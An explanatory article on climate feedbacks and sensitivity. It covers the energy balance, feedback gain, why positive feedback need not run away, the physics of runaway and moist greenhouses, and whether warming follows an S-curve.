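# Climate feedbacks, limits to warming and the credibility of catastrophe forecasts

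## How feedbacks set the amount of warming

A climate feedback is a process that warming triggers and that then increases or reduces the warming. Some people argue that global warming cannot run away because negative feedbacks (those that reduce warming) and human adaptation would make it follow an S-curve, accelerating at first and then leveling off. Whether warming has a limit and whether that limit is low enough to be safe are separate questions, but both depend on how a planet gains and loses heat.

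### The energy balance

The Earth receives energy as sunlight, reflects part of it and radiates heat to space as infrared light. The standard account of this energy budget is *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. On average, each square metre of the Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight, reflects about 100 and radiates about 239 as heat. The planet retains the remaining energy, roughly 0.7 watts, nearly all of it in the ocean.

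One equation describes how this budget changes:

N = F + λΔT

N is the energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet gains heat, in watts per square metre. F is the radiative forcing, a change in the energy budget caused by something other than the climate's own response, such as people adding carbon dioxide (CO2) to the air. ΔT is the rise in average surface temperature since the budget last balanced. λ (lambda) is the feedback parameter, the change in the planet's net energy gain for each degree of warming. In a stable climate λ is negative, because each degree of warming makes the planet lose energy faster. In *Statistical noise and missing forcing limit estimates of Earth's feedback*, Gyuleva, Knutti and colleagues (2026) compare λ to the restoring force on a displaced object.

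Suppose that CO2 doubles overnight and stays doubled. F jumps to about 4 watts per square metre. The surface has had no time to warm, so ΔT is zero and N is also 4. Heat then builds up. With λ at about −1.3, the first degree of warming cancels 1.3 of the 4 watts and leaves an imbalance of 2.7. A second degree leaves 1.4, and a third leaves 0.1. Warming stops when N gets back to zero, since no surplus remains to heat anything. Setting N to zero and rearranging gives the eventual warming:

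ΔT = −F/λ = 4/1.3 ≈ 3.1 °C

The forcing is still present at that point. The planet sheds as much energy as it absorbs only because it is 3.1 °C warmer, and it stays that warm for as long as the extra CO2 remains. "Stable" in this technical sense means only that the temperature settles at some level.

Modellers often estimate λ by instantly quadrupling CO2 in a simulated climate and running the simulation for 150 years. They plot N against ΔT for each year and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is λ, and the value of ΔT where the line reaches N = 0 is the eventual warming. The straight line is an approximation. Gyuleva and colleagues note that λ varies somewhat with the kind of forcing, the temperature already reached and which parts of the ocean warm most.

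### The Planck response

The largest component of λ is the Planck response, the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates to space. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a surface at 288 kelvin (15 °C) emits about 5.4 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The greenhouse effect keeps about 40% of what the surface emits from reaching space, so a little over 3 watts of the increase escape. More careful calculations, which Forster and colleagues review, give a Planck response of −3.22 watts per square metre per degree, with a 90% range of only −3.4 to −3.0.

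If nothing else changed as the planet warmed, λ would equal −3.22 and a doubling of CO2 would cause 4/3.22, or about 1.2 °C, of warming. UW Pressbooks' *Feedback*, a chapter of Dargan Frierson's textbook on climate change, applies the same arithmetic to the forcing that people had caused by 2022, about 2.9 watts per square metre. With the Planck response alone, that forcing would cause 0.9 °C of warming once the climate had fully adjusted. The Earth has already warmed by more than that and has not finished adjusting, so other processes must be amplifying the warming.

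### Why positive feedback need not run away

Those other processes turn 1.2 °C into about 3 °C. One can follow the amplification in rounds. In the first, the forcing warms the planet by 1.2 °C. That warming puts more water vapour in the air and melts some snow, and both changes make the planet take in more energy than before. To shed the additional energy the planet has to warm again, by some fraction f of the first 1.2 °C. The second warming brings about a third, which is f times the second, and so on:

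total warming = 1.2 °C × (1 + f + f² + f³ + ...)

This is a geometric series. When f is between 0 and 1, its infinitely many terms add up to a finite number, 1/(1 − f).

If f = 0.5, the terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which sum to 2, so the warming doubles from 1.2 °C to 2.4 °C and stops there. If f = 0.65, the sum is about 2.86 and the warming is roughly 3.4 °C, with 88% of it coming from the first five terms. If f = 1, every term is 1, so the series has no finite sum and the warming sustains itself.

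The fraction f is the gain, the share of the total warming that comes from feedbacks other than the Planck response. (The UW Pressbooks chapter calls f the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the multiplier 1/(1 − f).) The gain and the feedback parameter can each be calculated from the other, since λ = −3.22 × (1 − f). A λ of −1.3 corresponds to a gain of 0.6, and a gain of 1 corresponds to a λ of zero, which means the planet has no restoring force left. The rounds are a simplification, because in reality water vapour, snow and clouds all respond continuously and at the same time.

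A feedback gain of 0.6 or 0.65 more than doubles the warming, but the warming still ends because each round is smaller than the last. Positive feedback therefore doesn't have to cause runaway warming. Some people make the opposite mistake and argue that strong positive feedbacks cannot exist, because the Earth did not warm uncontrollably when CO2 was high in the past. Skeptical Science's *Does positive feedback necessarily mean runaway warming?* sets out to rebut this argument. The rounds shrink only because the gain is below 1. No law of diminishing returns guarantees that, so researchers have to establish it by measuring the feedbacks one at a time.

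### The fast feedbacks

Most of the feedback on warming within years to decades comes from water vapour, the lapse rate, surface reflectivity and clouds. The sizes below are the central estimates of Forster and colleagues, in watts per square metre per degree.

Water vapour is the strongest amplifier of warming. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, which is a powerful greenhouse gas, so less heat escapes. The effect is about +1.85 in satellite measurements and about +1.77 in climate models.

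Changes in the lapse rate, the rate at which air cools with height, partly offset the water vapour feedback. In the tropics, rising moist air releases heat as its vapour condenses, so the upper air warms more than the surface. Warm upper air radiates readily to space, which makes the feedback negative. Near the poles, the warming stays close to the ground and the feedback is positive, but the tropics outweigh the poles and the global figure is about −0.5. Models in which the air moistens more also tend to have a stronger lapse-rate effect, so researchers know the sum of the two feedbacks, estimated at +1.30, better than either one.

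Surface reflectivity (albedo) falls as snow and sea ice retreat and uncover darker land and water. This feedback matters a great deal in the Arctic but is modest globally, at about +0.35, partly because the atmosphere absorbs and scatters much of the light on its way down and back up. That cuts the effect on the planet's overall reflectivity by roughly two-thirds.

Clouds are the most uncertain feedback. They cool the Earth today because they reflect about 47 watts per square metre of sunlight and trap only about 28 watts of heat. The feedback depends on how they change with warming, and several changes happen together. High clouds rise as the air warms, so their tops stay cold and radiate little more heat than before, while the surface beneath them warms. As the subtropical oceans warm, more dry air mixes into the low clouds that shade them, and the cloud cover thins. A strengthening lid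 of warm air above those clouds helps maintain them, but not enough to cancel the loss. Over the Southern Ocean, ice clouds turn into liquid ones, which reflect more sunlight, giving a small negative feedback. The spreading anvil tops of tropical storm clouds may also shrink and let more heat escape.

The total cloud feedback is +0.42, with a 90% range from −0.10 to +0.94. Clouds are the only fast feedback that might strongly limit warming. Forster and colleagues put the chance of a negative total below 10%, because it would require a very large effect from either tropical anvils or Southern Ocean clouds, and current evidence supports neither. Even if clouds contributed nothing, the remaining feedbacks would keep the gain at about 0.5, and doubling CO2 would still cause about 2.5 °C of warming.

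The last group of feedbacks includes changes in vegetation, airborne particles and greenhouse gases other than CO2. Some amplify warming and others reduce it, and their effects nearly cancel. The last column of the table shows each estimate divided by 3.22, which is its contribution to the gain.

| Process | Central estimate (W/m² per °C) | 90% range | Contribution to gain f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck response | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | |
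| Water vapour and lapse rate | +1.30 | +1.1 to +1.5 | 0.40 |
| Surface reflectivity | +0.35 | +0.10 to +0.60 | 0.11 |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to +0.94 | 0.13 |
| Vegetation, particles, other gases | −0.01 | −0.27 to +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Net feedback parameter λ | −1.16 | −1.81 to −0.51 | 0.64 |

The net figure of −1.16 is a little weaker than the −1.3 in the worked example. It comes only from studies of individual processes and implies about 3.4 °C of warming per doubling of CO₂. The IPCC also considered the warming since the nineteenth century and evidence from past climates, which lowered its best estimate to 3 °C, equivalent to a λ of about −1.3.

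Feedbacks compound, so a modest new feedback adds much more warming when the climate's gain is already high. If clouds were the only feedback besides the Planck response, their +0.42 would add less than 0.2 °C to the warming from a doubling. When water vapour, lapse rate and surface reflectivity are also included, the same +0.42 adds about 0.9 °C.

### Is the net feedback negative or positive?

Climate scientists call the net feedback negative (−1.16) when they include the Planck response and positive (about +2.06) when they add up only the other feedbacks. Forster and colleagues rate both signs "virtually certain". Both figures describe the same climate, in which warming stops at nearly three times the level that the Planck response alone would allow. Confusingly, some papers reverse the sign of λ, so that a stable climate has a positive value. The everyday meaning of "positive feedback"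 can also mislead. In *The Planck response and the stabilization of the global surface temperature*, a short essay for the Hamburg climate research cluster CLICCS, Jochem Marotzke points out that the term means encouragement in ordinary speech but a push towards instability in physics.

The S-curve argument is right that a dominant negative feedback stabilises the climate, and Marotzke calls this feedback, the Planck response, the physical condition that makes any temperature goal possible. But the estimate of 3 °C per doubling already includes it. Anyone who accepts that estimate and then expects negative feedback to reduce it further is counting the Planck response twice. Warming below that estimate would require a damping process that is missing from the table, or one that researchers have badly underestimated.

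### Two measures of sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is how much the Earth would eventually warm if CO2 doubled from its pre-industrial level and the ice sheets stayed fixed. The full warming would take many centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly. The best estimate of ECS is 3 °C, with a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C.

The transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the moment CO2 has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes 70 years. The best estimate is 1.8 °C. TCR is smaller than ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat then. With F at 4 and λ at −1.3, a warming of 1.8 °C offsets 2.3 watts per square metre, and the remaining 1.7 are still heating the system. TCR is therefore the better guide to conditions within a lifetime, and ECS to the final temperature.

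Both definitions take the amount of CO2 in the air as given, so they leave out carbon-cycle feedbacks, the changes in how much CO2 land and ocean absorb or release. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases CO2 and methane. The added CO2 increases F in the energy balance equation but doesn't change λ. A complete forecast has to add the effect of these feedbacks separately.

ECS is also the warming per doubling of CO2, so it doesn't limit total warming. Two doublings would cause about 6 °C of warming if λ stayed constant, but in most climate models λ weakens as the world warms, which would make the warming larger.

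### Why each added tonne of CO2 counts for less

The forcing from CO2 grows with the logarithm of its concentration. Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine (2024), in *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming*, give the usual formula:

F ≈ 5.35 × ln(x/x₀)

Here x₀ is the starting concentration, x is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × ln 2, or 3.71 watts per square metre, whatever the starting value. The IPCC's figure is slightly higher, 3.93, because it also counts quick adjustments in clouds and air temperature that happen before the surface warms. This is where the round number of 4 comes from.

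CO2 absorbs infrared light most strongly at a wavelength of about 15 micrometres, and absorption falls off roughly exponentially on either side. Near this peak, the air is so opaque that only radiation from the cold stratosphere reaches space. Far from the peak, radiation from the warm surface escapes almost freely. Adding CO2 widens the range of wavelengths at which the air is opaque, and at the newly opaque wavelengths, weak radiation from the stratosphere replaces strong radiation from the surface. Because absorption falls off exponentially, each doubling of CO2 widens the range by the same amount.

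In *Why the Forcing from Carbon Dioxide Scales as the Logarithm*, Romps, Seeley and Edman (2022) compare the CO2 absorption band to a freight train climbing from the ground into the stratosphere. Each car carries an equal set of wavelengths and a lamp that dims as the surrounding air gets colder. Doubling CO2 moves the train forward by one car, in effect replacing a bright lamp at the surface with a dim one at the top. Their calculations show that each doubling adds roughly the same forcing from 4 to 4,096 parts per million (ppm), a range of ten doublings that covers every concentration of the past 300 million years. The steps are not exactly equal because the forcing also depends on the temperature of the stratosphere, as Mitevski, Polvani and colleagues (2025) stress.

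Going from the pre-industrial 280 ppm to 560 ppm takes 280 ppm of extra CO2. The next doubling, to 1,120 ppm, takes twice as much for the same forcing. A tonne of CO2 emitted at 560 ppm therefore adds half the forcing of a tonne emitted at 280 ppm, provided that the same share of it stays in the air. This slows warming, but forcing has no upper limit because it rises with the logarithm of the CO2 concentration. If the concentration grows by a constant percentage each year, forcing rises by the same amount each year.

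*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CO2 concentration of 425.6 ppm in 2025. That is 52% above the pre-industrial level and produces about 60% of the forcing of a doubling. Total human forcing, which includes other gases and the cooling effect of airborne particles, is about 3.10 watts per square metre, according to figures the same project (IGCC) published for policymakers. Dividing this by 1.3 gives an eventual warming of 2.4 °C, compared with the 1.37 °C that people had caused by 2025. The rest of the warming would come as the ocean takes up more heat. The 2.4 °C estimate applies only if the forcing stays constant, which is an artificial case. Continued emissions at today's rate would increase the forcing, and if emissions stopped, land and ocean would remove some of the CO2 from the air.

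## What "runaway warming" means

With a gain between 0 and 1, feedbacks increase warming, but it eventually stops. Some people call even this "runaway" warming, while climate scientists use the word for several more extreme processes. In *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), the former NASA climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues noted that the word's meanings range from warming that sets off the collapse of ice sheets to a planet as hot as Venus. Four meanings are common, each with its own test.

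| Meaning | Test | Does present warming meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified warming | Do feedbacks other than the Planck response add to the warming (gain above 0)? | Yes, the gain is about 0.6 |
| Self-sustaining warming | At constant forcing, does the energy imbalance grow as the planet warms (gain above 1)? | No |
| Runaway greenhouse | Does the planet absorb more sunlight than a moist atmosphere can emit as heat? | No, it absorbs about 240 W/m² and the limit is about 282 |
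| Point of no return | Would severe damage still follow if people stopped or reversed the forcing? | Disputed, and the answer differs from one kind of damage to another |

People who argue about whether warming can run away often misunderstand each other because one means the boiling of the oceans and another means the loss of Greenland's ice.

### Self-sustaining warming

Warming is self-sustaining when each degree increases the planet's energy imbalance instead of reducing it. The planet then warms faster as it gets hotter, even without additional external forcing, until the process driving the warming runs out or reverses.

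Runaway feedback has probably happened on Earth before. *Runaway Climate*, a draft book chapter (Hansen, 2026), describes the "snowball" episodes, the last of them about 600 million years ago. Sea ice spread towards the tropics and reflected so much sunlight that the gain reached 1 and the planet froze over. Volcanoes then added CO2 to the air until ice near the equator melted. The loss of reflective ice caused further warming, until too little sea ice remained to drive it. The sun has brightened by 6% since then, which makes another snowball implausible.

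In *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016) simulated a jump in temperature from a much milder starting point. Their planet had the Earth's rotation and sunlight but was covered entirely by ocean, with no sea ice. At 770 ppm of CO2, the climate warmed and settled at a temperate level. At 1,520 ppm, it kept warming until the average sea surface was above 330 kelvin (57 °C). To find the cause, they examined a matching run that used extra sunlight instead of extra CO2. Between 300 and 330 kelvin, the energy imbalance grew as the planet warmed. The tropical circulation weakened, tall storm clouds spread into regions that had been mostly clear of them, and their cold tops trapped heat. Above 330 kelvin, the clouds became so thick that they reflected enough sunlight to outweigh this effect, and the warming stopped. When Popp and colleagues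 cut CO2 back to 770 ppm, the planet stayed hot instead of returning to its earlier temperate state.

People could conceivably raise CO2 to 1,520 ppm, so the differences between the simulated planet and the Earth matter a great deal. The simulated planet started about 6 °C warmer than the Earth is today, and Popp and colleagues say the Earth would certainly need a larger forcing. Another version of their model, set up to represent the Earth, remained stable at 4,480 ppm and became unstable only at 8,960 ppm. Two other three-dimensional models, warmed with extra sunlight, also became much more sensitive over a range of high temperatures, but that range began at 310 to 315 kelvin.

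Nobody in this debate puts the present gain at 1. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2026), in *Don't panic*, a reply to Hansen's chapter, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.75. Hansen, who thinks the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC does, gives 0.7 to 0.75. Dessler adds that people warm the planet every year and it has not run away. That is good evidence about today's climate, at about 288 kelvin, but weaker evidence about a much hotter one, since the planet that Popp and colleagues simulated was also stable until it passed 300 kelvin.

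### The runaway greenhouse step by step

A runaway greenhouse depends on a limit to the heat that a moist atmosphere can emit. People often picture it as the ordinary water vapour feedback strengthened until the sea boils, but Goldblatt and Watson (2012) call this a misconception in *The Runaway Greenhouse*.

Much of the Earth's heat now leaves through the "water vapour window", a band of infrared wavelengths from about 8 to 13 micrometres that water vapour absorbs only weakly. Radiation from the surface can pass through this window straight to space, so a warmer surface loses more heat. As the planet warms, water vapour builds up in the air until it blocks this band too. Then only the upper part of the troposphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains the weather, can radiate to space.

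The temperature of that emitting layer no longer depends on the surface. In air that consists almost entirely of water vapour above an ocean, the temperature at each pressure is the temperature at which vapour condenses. A hotter surface evaporates more water, but the added vapour sits below the emitting layer and leaves it unchanged. The layer's emission therefore stays at a fixed value, called the Simpson–Nakajima limit. Simpson found the limit in 1927, and Nakajima and colleagues explained it in 1992. *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) gives a calculated value of 282 watts per square metre.

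Suppose a planet in this condition absorbs 290 watts of sunlight per square metre and emits 282, so it gains 8. The surface warms, but emission stays at 282, so the surplus is still 8. In the energy balance equation, λ has risen to zero.

The oceans then evaporate, but they do not boil like a kettle. By the time the surface reaches 100 °C, the added vapour has doubled the air pressure, which raises the boiling point above 100 °C. Some liquid ocean remains until the surface reaches 647 kelvin (374 °C), where liquid water and vapour stop being distinct. An ocean the size of the Earth's produces a steam atmosphere about 270 times as heavy as today's air.

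Warming ends when the planet can lose heat another way. Hotter gas radiates more at short infrared wavelengths, and some of this radiation can escape through a second window in water vapour's absorption, near 4 micrometres. Goldblatt and Watson, drawing on calculations from the 1980s, say that enough heat escapes this way to stop the warming once the surface reaches about 1,400 kelvin (roughly 1,130 °C). Goldblatt and colleagues raised the figure to about 1,600 kelvin. Both estimates assume that rising and sinking air mixes the whole atmosphere, which makes the temperature increase steeply towards the ground. *A cool runaway greenhouse without surface magma ocean* (Selsis, Leconte and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. So little sunlight reaches the bottom of a steam atmosphere that the deep layers can stay still, and the surface settles at about 1,250 kelvin. Melting the Earth's crust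 would take more than seven times the present sunlight.

Even the most extreme form of runaway warming has an upper limit, but that limit is a temperature that would kill everything on the planet. Proving that warming has a limit is therefore not reassuring until someone also shows what the limit is.

Venus shows what can follow a runaway. Ultraviolet light splits water molecules high in the steam, and the hydrogen escapes to space. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that a planet could lose an ocean like the Earth's this way within a few hundred million years. Venus has about a hundred times the Earth's proportion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that escapes less easily, which is evidence that it lost a lot of water. Losing an ocean also stops rain and rock weathering from returning volcanic CO2 to the crust, so the CO2 stays in the air. Venus now has an atmosphere about 90 times as massive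 as the Earth's and a surface temperature of around 450 °C.

### When the sun will cause it

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, about 40 below the limit. The sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years and will eventually close the gap. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) simulated this with a three-dimensional model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*. Their simulated Earth could no longer reach a balance once incoming sunlight rose above about 375 watts per square metre, compared with 341 today. The sun will not be that bright for at least a billion years.

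Dry air raises the threshold in their model. Air that sinks over the subtropics has already lost its moisture as rain, so these regions emit more heat than the limit for saturated air allows. One-dimensional models, which represent the whole atmosphere as a single column, cannot reproduce this, so they put the threshold lower. Clouds in the model add to the warming, whereas earlier researchers expected them to reduce it. They move higher as the planet warms, and their greenhouse effect grows faster than their reflection of sunlight.

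In *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023) used a three-dimensional general circulation model (GCM) to simulate the climate past the runaway threshold and into the hot state that follows. In the simulation, the equivalent of 15 metres of ocean took more than a century to evaporate. The whole ocean would take far longer, too long for them to simulate. When they removed the remaining ocean to imitate a planet that had run dry, the surface warmed by about 400 °C in a few decades.

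They also tried to reverse the process. In a simulation without CO2, the runaway began at 400 watts of incoming sunlight per square metre. It continued when they lowered the sunlight to 375 watts, but at 350 the planet returned to a temperate climate. Selsis and colleagues find that a steam atmosphere, once formed, could persist with slightly less sunlight than the Earth receives now. At today's level of sunlight, the Earth may therefore be able to sustain either a temperate climate or a steam atmosphere, and it is temperate partly because its earlier climate was temperate.

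### The moist greenhouse

A planet can also lose its oceans without reaching the limit on emitted heat. The Earth keeps its water because the tropopause, the top of the troposphere, is colder than −60 °C. Rising air loses nearly all its moisture there, so little water gets high enough for ultraviolet light to split it. As the surface warms, the tropopause rises to where the air is thinner but stays about as cold. Roughly the same amount of vapour can pass, but with less of the other gases, so vapour makes up a larger share of the air that gets through. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that this share grows 21-fold when the surface warms from 290 to 330 kelvin.

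Warming produces what researchers call a moist greenhouse once water vapour exceeds about 0.1% of the upper atmosphere, roughly a hundred times its present share. The planet still sheds all the energy it absorbs and its temperature is stable, but it loses water to space very slowly. According to *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019), the brightening sun will bring the Earth to this state in about 1.7 billion years if CO2 is at its pre-industrial level, and the oceans would last about another 1.4 billion years at the initial rate of loss. With twice as much CO2, the Earth reaches the threshold about 110 million years sooner.

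The hot state that Popp and colleagues found is a moist greenhouse. Its average sea-surface temperature of 57 °C would make the planet uninhabitable for people from the start, so the loss of water would not matter to them. Modellers disagree about whether a warming Earth would pass through such a state. In the simulations of Leconte and colleagues, the upper atmosphere stayed too cold and dry for much water to escape, and the runaway greenhouse came first. Wolf and Toon (2014), in *Three-dimensional Climate Simulations of Moist Greenhouse Atmospheres*, found that the moist greenhouse came first. In their model, the climate jumped from below 305 kelvin to above 330 when the sun was about 12.5% brighter than today, and a runaway greenhouse began only when it was more than 17.5% brighter.

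### Whether CO2 could trigger a runaway greenhouse

Goldblatt and Watson argued in 2012 that CO2 alone should not be able to cause a runaway greenhouse. A runaway requires the planet to absorb more sunlight than it can emit as heat. Extra CO2 makes the surface hotter, but once the climate has adjusted, the planet emits the same 240 watts per square metre as before, because it still absorbs the same amount of sunlight. Earlier one-dimensional calculations had found no runaway even with 100 bars of CO2, about a hundred times the pressure of today's atmosphere. The Earth would have to absorb about 45 more watts per square metre to reach the limit on the heat it can emit. Removing every low cloud would add 25, and turning all land into dark ocean would add 5.

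They considered the question open because nobody knew how clouds and humidity would behave in hot, steamy air. They also could not rule out a moist greenhouse, which older work had suggested would require more than 10,000 ppm of CO2.

A year later, Goldblatt and three other colleagues repeated the classic calculations with better data on how water vapour absorbs light. The limit on emitted heat fell from 310 watts per square metre to 282. The sunlight that a cloudless steam atmosphere would absorb rose from 222 to 294, which is above the new limit. This undermined the main argument of 2012, which treated absorbed sunlight as constant. If CO2 warms the planet, the air becomes moister and absorbs more sunlight, so CO2 could indirectly push the Earth over the limit.

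Goldblatt and colleagues calculated how close each concentration of CO2 would bring the Earth to that point. As a temperate planet warms, it at first emits more energy than it absorbs from sunlight, and this excess stops the warming. In their model, the greatest possible excess was 24 watts per square metre with pre-industrial greenhouse gases, 18 with 936 ppm of CO2 and 8 with 3,000 ppm. At 30,000 ppm there was no excess, and no temperate climate was stable. The 30,000 ppm figure was an arbitrary test value, so the threshold in this model could lie anywhere between 3,000 and 30,000 ppm. The model also represented clouds only by making the surface brighter. Goldblatt and colleagues thought that people were unlikely to cause a runaway, because none occurred in the Eocene epoch, some 50 million years ago, when the Earth was about 10 °C warmer and had a few thousand ppm of CO2.

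Their 3,000 ppm case represents the rapid burning of the large fossil fuel reserves, with some methane from frozen deposits. Ramirez, Kopparapu and colleagues (2014), in *Can increased atmospheric CO₂ levels trigger a runaway greenhouse?*, estimate that fossil fuels could raise CO₂ to ten times its pre-industrial level at most, or about 2,800 ppm. That is less than a tenth of 30,000 ppm, but forcing depends on how many times CO₂ doubles. Going from 280 to 3,000 ppm takes 3.4 doublings and going on to 30,000 takes another 3.3, so burning all the fossil fuels would take the Earth about halfway to the forcing at 30,000 ppm.

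Ramirez and colleagues used similar absorption data in a one-dimensional model and concluded that the older view, that CO2 cannot cause a runaway, is probably still right. Under the most alarmist assumptions they could make, their model came close to a runaway at 12 times pre-industrial CO2, barely more than fossil fuels might produce. They thought the real climate was probably stable and called for three-dimensional models to check. They also warned that CO2 from fossil fuels could make much of the planet uninhabitable for humans even without a runaway.

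In Wolf and Toon's three-dimensional model, ten times the present concentration of CO2 did not cause a runaway. They thought more than 0.2 bar of CO2, about a fifth of the pressure of today's atmosphere, might cause one. Chaverot and colleagues found that adding 376 ppm of CO2 to a CO2-free atmosphere lowered the sunlight needed for a runaway from 400 to 375 watts per square metre. But they started all their runaways with extra sunlight, and NCCR PlanetS, a Swiss research network, describes the role of greenhouse gases as a question for a follow-up project.

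Dessler offers a simpler estimate. The Earth is 40 watts short of the limit and a doubling of CO2 adds 4, so a runaway would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the pre-industrial concentration. This estimate is less reliable than the model results because it treats the heat that CO2 traps as if it were extra sunlight and ignores the additional sunlight that moister air absorbs. All of these estimates put the threshold above the CO2 concentration that burning fossil fuels could produce. The lowest threshold comes from a one-dimensional model with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The main remaining doubt is how clouds behave in a very hot climate.

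### Hansen and the "point of no return"

Hansen did more than most to bring the runaway greenhouse into public debate. In his 2009 book *Storms of My Grandchildren*, he wrote that burning all oil, gas and coal would bring a substantial chance of a runaway greenhouse. If people also burned tar sands and tar shale, he believed the "Venus syndrome" was "a dead certainty".

He based this partly on a climate model that grew more sensitive between four and eight times the normal CO2 level and crashed at sixteen times. In the 2012 paper, Hansen and colleagues explained that such crashes probably happen when some part of a complex model goes outside its valid range. They concluded that no plausible human forcing could cause a runaway greenhouse, though it could set off out-of-control feedbacks such as the disintegration of ice sheets. In *Sophie's Planet #7* (2020), an earlier draft of the 2026 chapter,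 Hansen gave the two dangers separate names. The "baked-crust" runaway is at least a billion years away and "nothing to worry about". The "existential threat" runaway would begin with the rapid breakup of the Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets and raise the sea by many metres.

Hansen is more openly self-critical in the March 2026 chapter. He writes that the discussion in the 2009 book was flawed because it did not distinguish the Venus syndrome from runaway climate, which he defines as a gain approaching 1. His colleague Gary Russell had since built a simpler model that could handle extreme climates, and Hansen concluded from it that most feedbacks have limited "ammunition". The sea-ice feedback, for example, ends when the ice is gone. Only water vapour has a practically unlimited supply, and in Russell's model it does not cause a runaway.

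That argument is stronger against a Venus-like outcome than against a jump to a moist greenhouse. Popp and colleagues suggest that the same model may lack a zone of very high sensitivity because it simplifies cloud physics, and clouds caused the jump in their own model.

Hansen now uses "runaway" chiefly for a climate that people have pushed past a "point of no return", after which they cannot prevent devastating consequences. The main example is the collapse of ice sheets. Dessler would call this a tipping point, a threshold beyond which feedbacks within part of the Earth system drive it into a different state. Hansen avoids that term because other scientists also apply it to changes that would reverse if the planet cooled.

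This meaning has little to do with the feedback gain. An ice sheet could pass the point of no return while the global temperature was leveling off, and sea level would keep rising afterwards. Evidence that warming follows an S-curve therefore cannot show that its consequences will follow one too.

Hansen believes the danger is close. He expects that the ocean's overturning circulation, the large-scale sinking and return of seawater, could shut down within decades and affect how fast the ice sheets melt. He accuses the IPCC of relying on models that respond far too slowly. But he does not claim that the Earth has already passed the point of no return, and he argues that the climate's delayed response leaves time to avoid it.

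## When warming accelerates and then levels off

An S-curve is a path over time that first gets steeper and then flattens. Bacteria in a dish follow one: the more there are, the faster they multiply, until food runs short. Applied to the climate, the argument has four steps:

1. Feedbacks make warming accelerate.
2. Every feedback weakens as the planet warms, or uses up its supply, as melting uses up ice.
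3. Warming therefore levels off.
4. It levels off at a temperature that people can tolerate.

If the forcing stops growing, warming eventually levels off, as it would even in a runaway greenhouse. But the first three steps don't establish the temperature at which it levels off, so the claim that this temperature is tolerable needs separate evidence. The claims that feedbacks cause acceleration and that all of them weaken are also doubtful, and testing them requires specifying which curve is meant.

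### A stable climate slows down from the start

After a sudden doubling of CO2, the energy imbalance shrinks with every degree of warming. The planet warms at a rate proportional to the imbalance, so it warms fastest at the very beginning and then ever more slowly. If a single layer of ocean stored all the heat, the warming after a time t would be:

ΔT(t) = (−F/λ) × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here τ (tau) is the heat capacity of the ocean layer divided by the size of λ. The planet completes 63% of its warming after one τ, 86% after two and 95% after three. The real ocean has a shallow layer that warms within years and a deep one that takes centuries, so the temperature rises quickly at first and then slowly for a long time. The curve flattens without first accelerating, so it is not S-shaped.

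Positive feedbacks do not change this shape as long as the gain stays below 1. Raising the gain from 0 to 0.6 multiplies both the final warming and τ by 2.5, so the planet starts warming at the same speed but continues for longer.

At constant forcing, warming accelerates only if the energy imbalance grows as the planet warms, which is what self-sustaining warming means. Otherwise, the acceleration must come from the forcing, because people or ecosystems disturbed by warming are adding greenhouse gases faster.

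### Emissions that rise and then stop

The history of emissions can produce a true S-shaped warming curve. The warming that CO2 causes is roughly proportional to the total CO2 people have emitted. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of climate models, gives the IPCC's best estimate of the ratio of warming to emissions as 1.65 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, with a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so the best estimate is about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2.

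Forcing rises with the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, so each tonne added to the air produces less forcing than the one before. Two other changes roughly offset this, which preserves the proportionality. As emissions accumulate, land and ocean absorb a smaller share of them, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. The ocean also draws heat away from the surface less effectively, so more of the eventual warming has already appeared.

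In the main experiment of Sanderson and colleagues, people emit 10 billion tonnes of carbon every year, close to the present rate. At the IPCC's ratio of warming to carbon emitted, the temperature rises steadily by about 0.17 °C per decade. After a century, warming in the more complex models ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 °C. A second experiment reduces emissions evenly to zero over the 50 years after that century. This adds another 250 billion tonnes of carbon, which should cause about 0.4 °C of warming, most of it in the early decades.

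If emissions grow before they decline, temperature follows an S-shaped curve, rising fastest when emissions peak. The curve levels off because people stop emitting. A forecaster who expects this curve is therefore predicting a change in energy policy, and cannot cite the curve as a reason why that policy is unnecessary.

Whether warming levels off after CO2 emissions end depends on the Zero Emissions Commitment, the further change in temperature from that point. Earlier model comparisons put the best estimate near zero, although individual models show some warming or cooling. When emissions stop, the ocean has not yet fully warmed in response to the forcing, but the forcing falls as land and ocean continue to remove CO2 from the air.

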